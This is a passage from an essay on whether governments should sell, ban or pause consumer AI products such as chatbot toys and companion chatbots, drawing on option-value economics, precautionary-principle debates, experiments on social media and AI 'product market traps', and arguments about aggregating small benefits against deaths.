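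Real research falls between these cases. If the moratorium has a chance *q* of revealing the truth, sale is better than a moratorium when *p* is below 4/(20 + 24*q*). This threshold is 1/11 if the research is certain to succeed, 1/8 if it has an even chance, and 1/5 if it has no chance. Hinduja's complaint that researchers will know about as little in 2031 as they do now is therefore serious. If he is right about California's halt, *q* is close to zero, and only a ban or a sale could be the best choice on these numbers. New York's task force should raise *q*, though nobody can say by how much.

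The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher worked out the general idea in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974). They considered land that could be developed now or later, where development is irreversible and information about its consequences arrives over time. A planner who compares developing the land now with preserving it, using only today's expectations, undervalues preservation, because preserving the land also allows a decision to develop it after learning more. Arrow and Fisher called the value this planner leaves out *quasi-option value*, a kind of option value, which is the value of keeping a choice open until more is known.

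In the toy model, at *p* = 0.1, a moratorium that yields no information is worth 3, and one that reveals the truth is worth 5.4. The difference of 2.4 is the quasi-option value as Fisher and Hanemann (1985) define it in *Quasi-Option Value*. Immediate sale is worth 5, so including this value changes the government's best choice from selling to waiting. The OECD's *Quasi-option value* instead measures the gain over the best option available without waiting, which is only 0.4. Both figures are correct, but the government would lose only the 0.4 by selling at once.

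Waiting is not always the better choice. Fisher and Hanemann note that quasi-option value is never negative but that the net benefit of preservation can be. Arrow and Fisher themselves wrote that an action may still be worth taking even if it is irreversible. Uncertainty can also have little effect on the decision in practice. The OECD describes a study of tropical forests in Costa Rica in which uncertainty justified more conservation, but ordinary questions about how to value the forest mattered considerably more. A legislature debating AI toys might likewise gain more from a better estimate of what the toys do for children than from a more refined theory of waiting.

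Whether waiting yields any information depends on how that information is produced. Fisher and Hanemann distinguish independent learning, in which research can proceed without the development, from dependent learning, in which only the development produces the information. Biologists can study the medicinal value of a forest's plants while the forest stands, but an oil company may have to drill to find out whether there is oil under the seabed. When learning is dependent, there is a stronger case for doing some development now.

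Chatbot toys involve both independent and dependent learning. A laboratory can test whether a toy gives children dangerous advice without selling any, but finding out whether children who grow up with the toy make fewer friends requires children to use it at home for years. A trial with a few hundred volunteer families might be enough. Fisher and Hanemann point out that the right policy depends on how much development the information requires. If a small trial reveals nearly as much as a full launch, dependent learning supports only the trial. California can also learn from states where the toys remain on sale, though not if every state imposes a moratorium at once.

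### Selling, watching and stopping

A government can also learn by letting the company sell the toy, watching what happens and stopping the sale after four years if there is proof of harm. A benign toy yields the full +10. A harmful one does 40 percent of its damage before the government stops the sale, which yields −16. The expected value is 10 − 26*p*, which is higher than an informative moratorium's when *p* is below 0.2. The threshold for selling rises from 9 percent to 20 percent only because the government can correct its mistake. Minimax regret still favours the moratorium, since watching and stopping risks a regret of 16.

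If the toy's effects can be learned only from real use, the comparison favours sale more strongly, because a moratorium yields no information. Selling and watching is then always better than a moratorium followed by sale (10 − 26*p* against 6 − 30*p*), and better than a ban up to *p* = 10/26, or about 38 percent. At *p* = 0.3, the first four years of sale lose 2 on average, but the chance of discovering that the toy is benign and keeping it on sale adds 4.2, for a total of 2.2.

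*How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans 2024) presents a model of this kind for AI. Society uses a technology in two periods, and the more it uses it in the first, the more likely any harm is to come to light. If society can then abandon the technology, full adoption at the start can be best even for a planner who expects a loss in the first period, provided the planner isn't too pessimistic. *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, a summary from the journal Economic Policy, gives misinformation and disruption to education as examples of harms that are hard to assess without real use.

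Acemoglu and Lensman reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2023). In their model, a new technology that speeds up growth may also turn out to be disastrous, and some industries that have adopted it will then be unable to give it up. Society learns about this risk over time, at a rate that does not depend on how many industries use the technology. It should therefore adopt the technology slowly at first and speed up only when it is fairly sure that no disaster is coming. If a government cannot set a different tax for each industry, they find that it may do well to prohibit the technology where it could do the most harm until the risk has fallen. Applied to consumer AI, this would be very close to a moratorium on AI toys while AI office software stays on sale.

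The two models differ mainly in what they assume about learning and reversal, and for consumer products both sets of assumptions are partly true. Gans himself finds that caution can be worthwhile when adoption is irreversible, and that the best course may then be to adopt the technology partially at first. His basic model also assumes that full use reveals the truth perfectly, which is doubtful for a diffuse harm such as loneliness. If millions of people grew slightly lonelier after companion chatbots appeared, researchers would still have to separate the chatbots' effect from that of everything else that changed in those years, and a government that allowed sales and watched for harm might not detect it.

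The toy example shows how much irreversibility matters. Let *h* be the share of the total harm that will occur even if the government stops the sale after four years. Selling and watching then beats an informative moratorium only when *p* is below 1/(1 + 10*h*). If the harm ends when the sale does, *h* is 0.4 and the threshold is 20 percent. If four years of sale make all the harm inevitable, *h* is 1 and the threshold falls back to 9 percent, the same as if the government could not stop the sale. A slow regulator also raises *h*, as does a product that is hard to withdraw in practice.

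A moratorium is therefore justified when two conditions both hold: people will learn something important while the product is off the market, and selling it in the meantime would do irreversible harm. If a toy gives bad advice that an update could correct, monitoring it may be enough. Damage to a small child's development is a much better reason to wait. This argument comes rather late for general chatbots. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest that schools may be unable to reverse their use of language models even if it becomes clear that students learn less. That would have been a reason to hold the models back before schools adopted them. Now that students use them, a moratorium can no longer preserve the original choice of whether to adopt them, and it does harm of its own that may be irreversible.

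Even expecting to learn more about a risk doesn't always favour early restraint. In *Scientific progress and irreversibility* (2000), Gollier, Jullien and Treich compare two societies using a product that may later prove toxic, with damage proportional to total use. The societies face the same risk, but only one expects the science to improve. That society has a reason to *learn then act*, because it can put off cutting back until it knows whether it needs to. But waiting increases its accumulated exposure, which is a reason to *act then learn*.

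Gollier and colleagues prove that expected scientific progress leads to earlier prevention only if "prudence", the tendency to save more when future income becomes riskier, is more than twice as large as risk aversion. For a planner whose attitude to risk stays constant in proportion to wealth, this condition holds only if the standard measure of relative risk aversion is below 1. They call such conditions restrictive but plausible. In a separate book chapter, Gollier and Treich conclude that the general advice to keep more options open under greater uncertainty has a weak economic basis, because other effects can work against it. A legislator's argument that "we'll know more in four years" could therefore support either waiting to sell or waiting to restrict. The choice depends on whether a mistaken sale or a mistaken restriction would be harder to correct.

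### Gardiner's conditions and companion chatbots

Maximin looks absurd as a general rule, but its defenders want to use it only in special circumstances. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner proposed the best-known restriction in 2006, drawing on John Rawls's work on justice. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets them out, his four conditions are:

1. Nobody can tell how likely the various outcomes are, or any estimate is very shaky.
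2. Gains beyond the minimum that maximin secures matter little to the decision-makers.
3. The options that maximin rejects have unacceptable outcomes.
4. The outcomes under consideration are realistic, so that only credible threats count.

Gardiner uses insurance as an everyday example. A family pays a modest premium, which it won't miss much, to avoid the loss of its house. He also thinks disagreements about climate change are mostly about whether the rule's conditions hold, not about the rule itself. *There is no core to precaution* disputes this approach, arguing that no single rule captures what people mean by precaution. The conditions are still a useful test for a ban on companion chatbots for adults, even for someone who doubts that they define precaution.

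Gardiner's first condition, about likelihoods, holds for only some harms. Nobody has a secure estimate of what twenty years with an artificial companion does to a person's friendships. For harms that appear within weeks, estimates should become more secure, because adults already use these products and researchers can compare users with similar people who don't use them. If the condition is met today, it may not be met in a few years, which is a reason to prefer a moratorium to a ban.

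At least some of the threats are realistic enough. A distressed user could plausibly follow a chatbot's bad advice or withdraw from other people. The idea that human friendship will largely disappear is much more speculative, so Gardiner's fourth condition would exclude it from the decision.

Gardiner's third condition is harder to meet. A government that allows the sale cannot rule out a user's suicide, which is an unacceptable outcome. But the minimum that a ban guarantees must also be acceptable. Life without a chatbot is plainly acceptable for someone with family and friends, but for the widower whose chatbot is his main company, the worst case under a ban might be severe isolation. Applying maximin then means comparing two terrible outcomes, and the ban's is not obviously better.

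Users of companion chatbots are least likely to meet the second condition. Gardiner frames it in terms of what "decision-makers" care about. This works for insurance, because the family that decides also pays the premium. But when legislators ban a product, its users lose it, and a legislator who has never wanted an artificial companion can easily care little about the gains from having one. The condition therefore has to be about what users care about if it is to protect anyone.

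Losing the chatbot would matter little to users who treat it as a passing amusement and have plenty of others, but the widower would miss it every evening. How often people use the product doesn't settle how much they value it, since a dependent user may spend hours on it and wish to stop. But it would be rash to assume that heavy users get nothing they care about. The people with most to lose from a ban are probably often those most at risk from the product, because lonely people are more likely both to value its company and to become dependent on it. This weakens the case for a ban, since the second condition then fails for the users for whom the third is strongest.

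The economist Jonathan Aldred instead takes the second condition to mean that some outcomes are so bad that no possible gain could outweigh them. On this reading, the users' enjoyment no longer matters, because no amount of evening company could make up for a death. This saves the argument for a ban, but the same reasoning would apply to bicycles and swimming pools, which also kill some of their users. Almost nobody thinks the pleasure they give is irrelevant to whether shops may sell them.

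AI toys for small children come much closer to meeting all four conditions. Their long-term effects are unknown, and harm to a child's development is a realistic worry and would be unacceptable if severe. The guaranteed minimum is a childhood with ordinary toys, and most children would lose little by it. An unreleased companion chatbot for adults is an intermediate case because no one depends on it, but lonely people might gain a great deal from it.

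### Peterson's theorem

In 2006, the philosopher Martin Peterson published a proof that precautionary rules are incoherent as rules for choosing actions, a stronger objection than the complaint that they are too cautious. *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?* (Boyer-Kassem, 2017) sets out the more powerful of Peterson's two theorems, which shows that four premises cannot all be true.

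The first premise is a deliberately weak version of precaution. An outcome is "fatal" if it is bad enough to trigger the principle. If two actions could lead to equally bad fatal outcomes, and one is sufficiently more likely to do so, the other is better. The premise excludes negligible risks. Peterson thought no supporter of precaution could reasonably reject it.

The second premise, which Peterson named after Archimedes, is that a better chance of a good ordinary outcome instead of a poor one can exactly balance some non-negligible increase in the chance of a fatal outcome. The other two premises are standard in decision theory. Under *dominance*, if one action turns out at least as well as another whatever happens, the other is not preferable. Under *total order*, people can compare any two actions, and their preferences are consistent: if A is better than B and B is better than C, then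 A is better than C.

A chain of small changes shows roughly how trade-offs and precaution conflict. Suppose a companion chatbot has eleven versions, numbered 0 to 10. Each is slightly better company than the one before and slightly more likely to lead to a user's death, and the two changes balance exactly. Each version is then as good as the one before, so version 10 must be as good as version 0. But if the ten small increases in risk add up to a "sufficiently" large one, precaution requires that version 0 be better than version 10, which contradicts their being equally good.

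Boyer-Kassem accepts the theorem's logic but disputes its premises. The theorem assumes that people can list the possible outcomes, whereas many supporters of precaution think precaution matters most when people cannot list them. The trade-off premise also contradicts the idea of a fatal outcome, which is that some results are too bad for ordinary benefits to make up for. Someone who accepts precaution in this sense has already rejected the trade-off premise, so she does not contradict herself.

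Boyer-Kassem's remaining objection is that Peterson's version of precaution considers only the most likely fatal outcome of each action. He imagines a leaking nuclear plant and two ways to repair it. To use invented numbers, suppose that the first repair kills the team if a certain fault is present, which has a 20 percent chance. The second kills the team if any of five different faults is present, each with a 10 percent chance, and only one fault is possible at a time. Peterson's premise favours the second repair because 10 percent is less than 20 percent, even though that repair has a 50 percent chance of killing the team.

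In *Yes, The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent* (2017), Peterson argued that each objection could be answered. To the first, he replied that the theorem requires only that the outcomes *could* be ranked, not that the decision-maker knows the ranking. Boyer-Kassem largely conceded this point in *The Precautionary Principle Has Not Been Shown to Be Incoherent* (2017) but held to his other objections. He thinks the theorem really shows where precaution departs from cost-benefit analysis. On this view, whether to accept trade-offs is a question of values, and a person can accept or reject them without being irrational.

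Stefánsson (2018), in *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle*, makes the theorem harder to avoid by proving a version in which the extra benefit need only *at least* make up for the extra risk, so nobody has to find an exact balance. He answers the nuclear example by merging the five faults into one, because they all lead to the same outcome. Applied to the resulting choice between 20 percent and 50 percent, Peterson's premise favours the safer repair. Examples with several different fatal outcomes are harder, and he handles them by limiting the premise to simple cases, in which each action has a single fatal outcome. This is enough because a general principle that has a false implication for simple cases is itself false. He also considers a rule that ignores any catastrophic risk below a threshold. The rule avoids the inconsistency, but many small risks may together exceed the threshold,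 so a regulator who uses it can't judge products one at a time and would have to assess every product and policy at once, which is impossible.

Boyer-Kassem seems right that the theorem does not refute someone who rejects all trade-offs with fatal outcomes. But this defence is of little use to supporters of a halt on consumer products. A legislature that lets families buy bicycles has accepted some risk of a child's death in exchange for ordinary pleasures, and it cannot reject such trade-offs only for products that contain a chatbot. *The Precautionary Principle and Expert Disagreement* describes Peterson's own alternative, which is to use precaution to guide what officials should believe, not what they should do. That would leave the choice between sale, ban and moratorium to some other rule.

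Stewart (2025), in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*, suggests a more practical way to resolve the conflict. He first strengthens Peterson's results so that they hold even when some outcomes or likelihoods cannot be compared. He then proposes that the conflict may arise because people apply trade-offs and precaution at the same time, and considers applying them one after the other. A decision-maker would first keep every option that has the highest expected value under at least one reasonable set of probabilities, then use a cautious rule to choose among them.

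If estimates of *p* for the invented toy range from 2 to 15 percent, Stewart's first step removes the ban, which is never the best option in that range. Sale and the moratorium remain, and maximin selects the moratorium. If the estimates ranged only from 2 to 8 percent, only sale would remain, and maximin would not be needed. Maximin is also unnecessary over the full range if the government can sell the toy, watch it and stop the harm after four years, because that option is better than the others at every estimate. If the harm can't be stopped, the moratorium remains an option after the first step.

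## Adding up the social cost of a product people choose to use

In the invented example, a benign toy was worth +10 to society and a harmful one −40. A real regulator has to estimate such figures, and the obvious place to start is what people choose. If a woman pays for a product, or spends an hour a day using it, it presumably does her some good. Economists call this inference *revealed preference*. It supports a simple objection to halting any popular product: millions of people have tried it and want to keep it, so taking it away makes them worse off.

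The objection is serious, because people know things about their own lives that no regulator does. But it proves less than it seems to, even if every user is well informed and has perfect self-control.

One gap is that a product can harm people who had no part in the choice to use it. *Generative AI as a Non-Convex Supply Shock* (2026) models a market in which AI-generated content makes good work harder to find. In the model, if consumers mind this "information pollution" enough, a fall in the cost of producing AI content reduces total welfare, even though prices also fall. Someone who publishes one more machine-written travel guide bears almost none of the resulting harm.

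The other gap concerns the alternative people have in mind when they choose. A student deciding whether to delete TikTok compares having it with being the only one of her friends without it. She cannot choose a world in which TikTok doesn't exist. If being left out is bad enough, she will keep the app, and ask for a lot of money to give it up, while wishing nobody had invented it. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025) call this a *product market trap* in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*.

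### The value of access and the value of existence

Let *S* be what using a product is worth to someone, after she has paid for it, given that other people use it. Let *c* be the non-user cost, which is the loss she would suffer by going without the product because others have it. The value to her of the product's existence, compared with a world without it, is then

*W* = *S* − *c*.

If her well-being in a world without the product is zero, it falls to −*c* when others use the product and she doesn't. Using it raises her well-being by *S*, to *S* − *c*. She will therefore use the product whenever *S* is above zero, but she gains from its existence only if *S* is greater than *c*. If *S* is $30 and *c* is $50, she is in a trap, because she would turn down $20 to quit alone but would pay up to $20 for everyone to quit. Someone who doesn't use the product loses *c* and has no *S* to offset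 it.

Economists usually measure consumer surplus by adding up *S*. This is correct if *c* is zero, and Bursztyn and colleagues point out that most earlier work on such products assumed it was. The non-user cost can also be negative. A man who never uses a chatbot may benefit if his doctor uses one to write clearer letters, in which case *S* understates the product's value.

A halt removes a product from everyone at once, and *W* is what a user loses when that happens. *S* is what she would lose if she alone had to give up the product. For some products, *W* and *S* have opposite signs, so she would lose in one case and gain in the other.

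### TikTok and Instagram on campus

In July 2023, Bursztyn and colleagues recruited American college students for an experiment on TikTok. Their final sample had 371 users and 336 non-users. They asked the users how much money they would need to deactivate their accounts for four weeks. A computer would then draw a random offer. A student whose price was below the offer would receive the full offer and deactivate, while one who wanted more would keep her account. Students did best by answering honestly, because inflating their price could only make them miss an offer they would have liked.

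Each user answered for three situations. In the first, she alone would deactivate. In the second, the researchers would already have asked all the other participating students at her university to deactivate for money. In the third, she would decide whether all participating students, herself included, would lose access for four weeks or keep it. The researchers told students they would carry out a campus-wide deactivation if they recruited two-thirds of the university. A second group of students answered the same questions about Instagram.

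| Average value to users of four weeks' access | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Others keep their accounts (*S*) | $55 | $47 |
| Others have been asked to leave | $39 | $37 |
| Everyone has access, compared with nobody (*W*) | −$24 | −$6 |
| Implied non-user cost (*c* = *S* − *W*) | $79 | $53 |

The average TikTok user wanted $55 to leave alone but would have paid $24 for everyone on campus to leave together. The difference implies that being without TikTok while others kept it would cost her about $79 over the four weeks. However, 40 percent of TikTok users would not have paid anything to have the app switched off. Non-users would have paid $65 on average to switch it off for others. Since they have no *S*, this is a direct estimate of their own *c*, and it is reasonably close to the $79 implied for users.

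The middle row of the table shows that the average TikTok user still wanted $39 to leave after the others had been asked to leave. Students would like everyone else to leave while they stay, as in a prisoner's dilemma. A voluntary pact to quit would therefore tend to break down, because each member would gain by going back. An enforced halt would not have this problem.

One reason to doubt the figures is that the questions had different scales. Students could say that they would pay to shut down TikTok for everyone, but not that they would pay to quit alone, so the question about quitting could not yield large negative values. The researchers therefore recalculated the average on the extreme assumption that every student who would have quit for nothing valued the app at −$210. *S* fell to $38, which would still leave a non-user cost of $62.

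The experiment also covered map apps, which few people should feel left out for not using. Users valued everyone's access to maps less than their own, but still well above zero. Some of the gap for TikTok may therefore reflect something other than being left out, such as a wish that other people would spend less time on their phones. But because the value for maps stayed positive, the wording of the questions alone probably didn't make a popular app appear unwanted.

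The sample is a bigger limitation. Only 57 percent of the TikTok users who started the survey agreed to take part, and those who refused probably liked their apps more. In the Instagram version, 39 percent of those who refused said they would rather live in a world without Instagram, compared with 57 percent of those who agreed to take part. The students were mostly women, and nobody under 18 took part. The researchers never carried out the campus-wide deactivation because they did not recruit two-thirds of the students at any university. They concede that their instructions came close to deception, though participants in the second wave thought there was about a 45 percent chance that the deactivation would happen.

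Four weeks is also a short time. Sixty percent of the TikTok users would have paid for a month without the app on campus, but only 33 percent said they would prefer a world without it. Perhaps some of them wanted a break from TikTok rather than its abolition. But a campus-wide deactivation would leave friends elsewhere on the platform, so it would remove only part of the pressure to use it. The true *W* for a world without TikTok could therefore be lower still.

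Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026), in *Product market traps in social media*, do not conclude that governments should ban social media for adults. They note that many students want the platforms to exist, and that older adults may worry less about missing out. They would start with the features that make non-users worse off. For example, TikTok hides comments on its videos from people without an account, which raises *c* without improving the product for anyone. Limiting such features could free some people from the trap without taking the app from those who like it. Some of the researchers also founded a company that organises collective breaks from social media, so they have an interest in one of the solutions they discuss.

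### Parents who buy AI and would rather ban it

Even a teenager who does not care about gossip can lose out when classmates use AI. If teachers grade students against each other, or universities have a fixed number of places, one student's better homework lowers another's standing. Suppose AI adds five marks to everybody's essays. The order of the class stays the same, but everyone has paid for a subscription and perhaps practised less.

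Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *Social dynamics of AI adoption in parents’ educational decisions*, tested for this kind of race in experiments with about 2,000 parents of teenagers in the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom. Parents said how much they would pay for three months of a premium chatbot, normally $60, that their child could use for schoolwork without restrictions. Each parent gave four prices, one each for if 20, 40, 60 or 80 percent of the teenagers in their state used AI. They offered $1.83 more for every 10-point rise in peer use, or about $11 more at 80 percent than at 20 percent, an increase of more than 60 percent.

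This is a problem for anyone who measures benefits by willingness to pay. The chatbot is the same in all four situations, but as its use spreads, a survey of consumer surplus would record about $11 more benefit per subscription, although the only change may be that the children without it are further behind.

Parents might instead take AI's popularity as a sign of quality. To test this, the researchers told some parents that 40 percent of teenagers used AI and others that 80 percent did. The parents who heard the higher figure did not think the product was any better, and they were no less inclined to ban it. Asked why they let their children use AI while favouring a ban, about a fifth of parents mentioned the fear of falling behind, the most common type of answer.

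In the first experiment, with 993 parents, a random half also read a warning that students with access to a chatbot had later done worse on a test without it. The warning clearly changed what parents believed about AI and reasoning skills but barely changed what they would pay. However, 57 percent of the parents who read it said they would prefer that no student be allowed to use AI tools, compared with 44 percent of the others. A parent who supports such a ban can still buy the subscription without contradicting herself, because her purchase depends on *S* while her support for the ban depends on *W*.

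A race does not explain everything here, though. A mother who has just learned that AI may weaken her child's reasoning should offer less for it whatever other children do, because the harm reduces *S* as well as *W*. Perhaps one short warning was too weak to make her apply it to her own child. In a follow-up, parents also read a summary of a policy report that concluded the risks of AI in education may outweigh the benefits, and this time they offered less on average. They still offered more when more of their child's peers used AI, so the information reduced demand without ending the race.

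Support for a ban also depended on the type of tool. In a small experiment with 202 parents, 56 percent supported banning an app that solves mathematics problems for the student, while 39 percent supported banning one that acts as a tutor. As peer use rose, the amount parents were willing to pay increased about equally for both apps. If schools acted on these preferences, they would restrict the problem-solving apps and keep the tutoring apps.

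The experiments do not yield a figure for *W*. Parents' decisions about the subscription involved real money, but they could support a ban without giving anything up, and nobody asked what they would give up to get one. The prices also came from parents, and a teenager who has to write the essays might name very different ones.

### A surplus of $172 billion

Surveys of what chatbots are worth to their users are much more favourable. In *What is Generative AI Worth?*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) asked American users whether they would give up all AI tools for one month for a sum of money, chosen at random for each person from between $1 and $500. They estimated the tools' average value from the share of users who accepted each sum.

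In July 2025 the average user would have wanted $98 to give up AI for a month. By March 2026 this had risen to $124.50. Multiplied by the number of adult users and by twelve months, these averages give a surplus of about $116 billion a year in the first survey and $172 billion in the second. The median was much lower, at about $3.40 in 2025 and $11.50 in 2026. A minority with very high valuations accounts for most of the total, and 12 percent turned down even $500. The payments were hypothetical, so people may have overstated what they would need. However, valuations were capped at $500, which lowers the average.

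However good the estimate is, it cannot detect a trap, because only the respondent gives up AI while colleagues, classmates and competitors keep it. The first question in the TikTok experiment had the same limitation, and researchers who had stopped there would have reported a benefit of $55 per user from an app that most of those users would have paid to switch off. The survey also can't show whether higher values for AI in 2026 mean that the tools had improved, as its researchers suggest, or that life without them had become harder.

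Brynjolfsson and colleagues say that their analysis is not a full welfare analysis and leaves out harms and benefits to others. Their figures still indicate how large a non-user cost an opponent of AI would have to show. For the average *W* of users to be zero, the average non-user cost would have to be $124.50 a month, or about $1,500 a year. That seems high for someone who uses a chatbot to plan meals, but more plausible for a programmer whose employer expects everyone to work as fast as AI allows. At the median, a non-user cost of $11.50 a month would be enough.

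The question also covered every AI tool at once. A halt on one kind of product, such as companion chatbots, would cost most users much less than $124.50, because they could keep using the others.

### How sensible choices can make everyone worse off

Baumann, Akçay and Plotkin (2026), in *Generative artificial intelligence reduces social welfare through model collapse*, use a mathematical model to argue that AI can lower welfare even when each person has a good reason to use it. In their model, people work in pairs on a joint product, such as a report or a class assignment. Each person can do her share by hand, leave it to AI or do nothing, and whatever she contributes benefits her partner as much as herself. AI saves effort, but its output gets worse as more people use it because developers train new models on the output of old ones. Researchers call this decline *model collapse*.

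In the paper's illustrations, a share of work done by hand is worth 2.25 to each partner and takes effort valued at 2 from the worker. Without AI, everyone works by hand and ends up with 2.25 + 2.25 − 2 = 2.5. With AI, the effort falls to 1.5, so the first person to use it gets 3, and others copy her.

As more people use AI, the quality of AI work falls. If model collapse is strong, the population settles with half the people using AI and an AI share worth only 1.75 to each partner. An AI user then gains 1.75 − 1.5 = 0.25 from her own share, and someone working by hand gains 2.25 − 2 = 0.25, so neither has a reason to switch. But the average partner's contribution has fallen from 2.25 to 2, so everyone ends up with 2.25 in total, less than the 2.5 they had before AI arrived. In the terms used above, *S* is zero, *c* is 0.25 and *W* is −0.25.

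Baumann and colleagues prove more generally that AI always lowers welfare if people would have done the task without it and model collapse is strong enough that some still do it by hand. As in the example, this is because those who work by hand put in the same effort as before but get less from their partners, and AI users do no better than those who work by hand.

AI can also raise welfare in the model. It does so when people use it for tasks that nobody would otherwise bother with, such as transcribing a meeting. If model collapse is weak, everyone may use AI and still gain, as long as the effort saved outweighs the loss of quality. But if people get into the habit of using AI for transcripts and then use it for journalism as well, the gain from the transcripts may not make up for the worse journalism.

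All of this depends on two assumptions about AI: that it never does better work than a person, and that its work deteriorates as use grows. The first is already false for many tasks. The second does not fit recent experience, since chatbots have improved a great deal while their use has grown. Developers can filter what they train on, or keep an older model if the new one is worse. The paper's title therefore states as fact something that holds only under conditions developers have so far avoided.

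The general pattern could still arise in other ways. In *Braess's paradox of generative AI* (2025), a chatbot draws people away from a forum that becomes less useful as its members leave, and users can end up worse off than if the chatbot didn't exist. In *Cognitive Debt* (2026), each person who lets AI do her thinking weakens society's ability to check what AI produces, while competition pushes everyone to use it more than they would collectively prefer. These models show that a negative *W* is possible for AI, but not how large any of the effects are.

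### Costs that resist pricing

Even with a perfect measure of *W*, a regulator who wanted the total for society would have to add up *W* for users and non-users, add the companies' profits, and subtract any harm missing from these valuations. If a man knows that his chatbot makes him lazy and uses it anyway, he has presumably allowed for this in the price he names, so subtracting it would count it twice. The missing harm is harm that people don't notice or misjudge, and harm to people who weren't asked for a valuation.

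Surveys that ask users what a chatbot is worth to them could miss the loss of contact with other people. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid 625 regular ChatGPT users $40 a week to stop using AI assistants, some for two weeks and some for only a day. Most had used AI mainly for practical tasks, yet those who stopped for two weeks became slightly less lonely than the others and saw more people in person. Some said they had asked friends or colleagues for help they would otherwise have sought from AI. A user putting a price on her chatbot is unlikely to think of the colleague she no longer asks for help, and no survey measures what that colleague has lost.

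This loss is hard to value, because loneliness fell by about a tenth of a standard deviation and there is no accepted way to convert that into dollars. The experiment also doesn't measure *W*, because the participants' friends all kept their AI. If everyone stopped using AI, people might turn to each other more, or they might find their friends too busy with the extra work.

Some social costs are easier to price than others. Economists could estimate how much weaker learning reduces a student's later earnings, but the estimate would arrive years after the decision on whether to halt the product. It would be much harder to price worse manners, or what a toddler misses when she talks to an AI toy bear instead of another child. The toddler can't put a value on that loss, and her parents may not know what she has missed. Some benefits are also hard to price, such as the confidence of an immigrant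 who no longer needs a relative to write her letters.

Leaving such effects out counts them as zero, while inventing a figure lets the regulator reach any answer she likes. A more honest method is to ask how large the unpriced harm would have to be to change the result. For general chatbots, the unpriced harm and the non-user cost would together have to reach about $1,500 per user per year on the Stanford figures. Nobody has measured the surplus from an AI toy bear, but if a family values it at only $20 more than an ordinary bear, a modest harm would outweigh that benefit. A regulator can use this comparison to see which products to worry about, though adding up can't settle by itself whether a halt is fair.

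### What is missing for adults

No published study appears to have measured *W* for adults' use of chatbots, and opinion polls give only a rough hint. TechRadar's *It's not just you* reports YouGov polling in which 42 percent of British adults, and 55 percent of those aged 18 to 24, said they would get rid of generative AI entirely if they could. In the United States, Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 5,119 adults in February. According to Tech Newsday's *Americans are using AI chatbots more than ever, but most remain skeptical* (2026), about half used chatbots, but only 16 percent expected AI to have a positive effect on society over the next 20 years, while 40 percent expected a negative one.

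Heavy use alongside gloomy expectations could mean that users are trapped, or that users are mostly content and the gloom comes from everyone else. Polls also show how many people hold a view but not how strongly they hold it. In the campus experiments, a larger share of Instagram users than of TikTok users wanted a world without their app, yet the TikTok users would have paid four times as much for a month without theirs. To measure *W* for chatbots, researchers would have to ask the third TikTok question of, say, all the staff of a large company, and persuade them that their answers might count.

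Until someone does this, we can still ask which products are likely to have a large non-user cost. For companion chatbots it is probably small, because few people feel left out when a neighbour spends the evening talking to one. *W* is then close to *S*, and a supporter of a halt has to rely on harms that users misjudge or that fall on others. The non-user cost of AI toys is probably also small while few children own one, but it could grow if all but one of the children in a nursery class had a talking bear.

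A trap is most plausible with general chatbots, at school and in competitive jobs. But adult work is less purely competitive than class rank. If every accountant finishes in half the time, clients get their accounts sooner or pay less for them, and those gains don't cancel out.

A halt also has to cover the people who compete with each other. If one school bans AI for homework, its students no longer have to keep up with classmates who use it, but they still compete for university places with students from schools that allow it. The students at the school with the ban therefore lose something close to *S*, the loss a wider halt would have spared them.

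## Consent, fairness and the limits of adding up

Suppose economists could measure all these costs and benefits, and they found that a chatbot did more good than harm. A mother whose son killed himself after months of talking to it could accept every figure and still object that nobody has the right to trade her son's life for strangers' convenience. If they found more harm than good instead, an adult who enjoys his companion chatbot could also accept the figures and still ask why other people's losses should decide how he spends his evenings.

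### A small convenience for millions and a few deaths

Suppose a chatbot saves ten million people six minutes a day, but each year also leads to the suicides of ten users who would otherwise each have lived another 50 years. It saves a million hours a day, and the ten deaths take away about 4.4 million hours of life, so five days of use make up the loss. An hour of avoided paperwork is worth less than an hour of life, but even if it were worth only a fiftieth as much, the chatbot's total benefit would exceed its total harm within the year.

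Norcross (1997) defends this kind of reasoning in *Comparing Harms* with a chain of comparisons. A million broken legs are plausibly worse than one death, and ten billion mild headaches are plausibly worse than a million broken legs. If so, ten billion mild headaches are worse than one death. To break such a chain, someone would have to name a misfortune so bad that one case is worse than any number of slightly milder ones. Death is the obvious candidate, but Norcross doubts that anyone who thinks about it seriously believes one death is worse than the severe mutilation of everyone in the universe.

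He uses speed limits to argue that most people already accept such trades. A national limit of 50 miles an hour in the United States would almost certainly save many lives a year, and the main drawback would be inconvenience, yet few people think the government is obliged to impose one. Anyone who thinks it is must explain why the limit shouldn't be 40 or 30, or why private cars should be legal at all.

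Norcross argues that although drivers choose to take the risk, many of the victims do not, including children, pedestrians and people who breathe the extra pollution. He doesn't think parents' consent solves the problem either, because killing a child to cure other people's headaches would seem no better if the victim came from a group of children whose parents had agreed to a random draw.

Norcross (1998), in *Great harms from small benefits grow*, reaches the same conclusion with an argument about risk. It is better for one person to die than for five million people each to run a one-in-a-million risk of dying, which would kill five on average. Most people would rather run that risk than have a headache all day. It follows that five million such headaches are worse than one death.

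If Norcross is right, a few deaths a year can't by themselves justify halting a chatbot, any more than they justify banning cars. This seems correct, but it applies only to the deaths that remain after affordable precautions. Accepting the deaths that come with a speed limit doesn't mean a carmaker may leave faulty brakes unrepaired. Likewise, the argument doesn't excuse a company that could have prevented a death by responding better to users in crisis.

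The best-known example on the other side comes from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's 1998 book *What We Owe to Each Other*. *Philosophers and the World Cup* (Bertram 2006) quotes it. Equipment has fallen on Jones's arm in the transmitter room of a television station, and he is receiving extremely painful shocks. To rescue him, the station must interrupt a World Cup match for fifteen minutes. His injury won't get worse if he waits an hour for the match to end. Scanlon thought the station should rescue him at once, however many people were watching.

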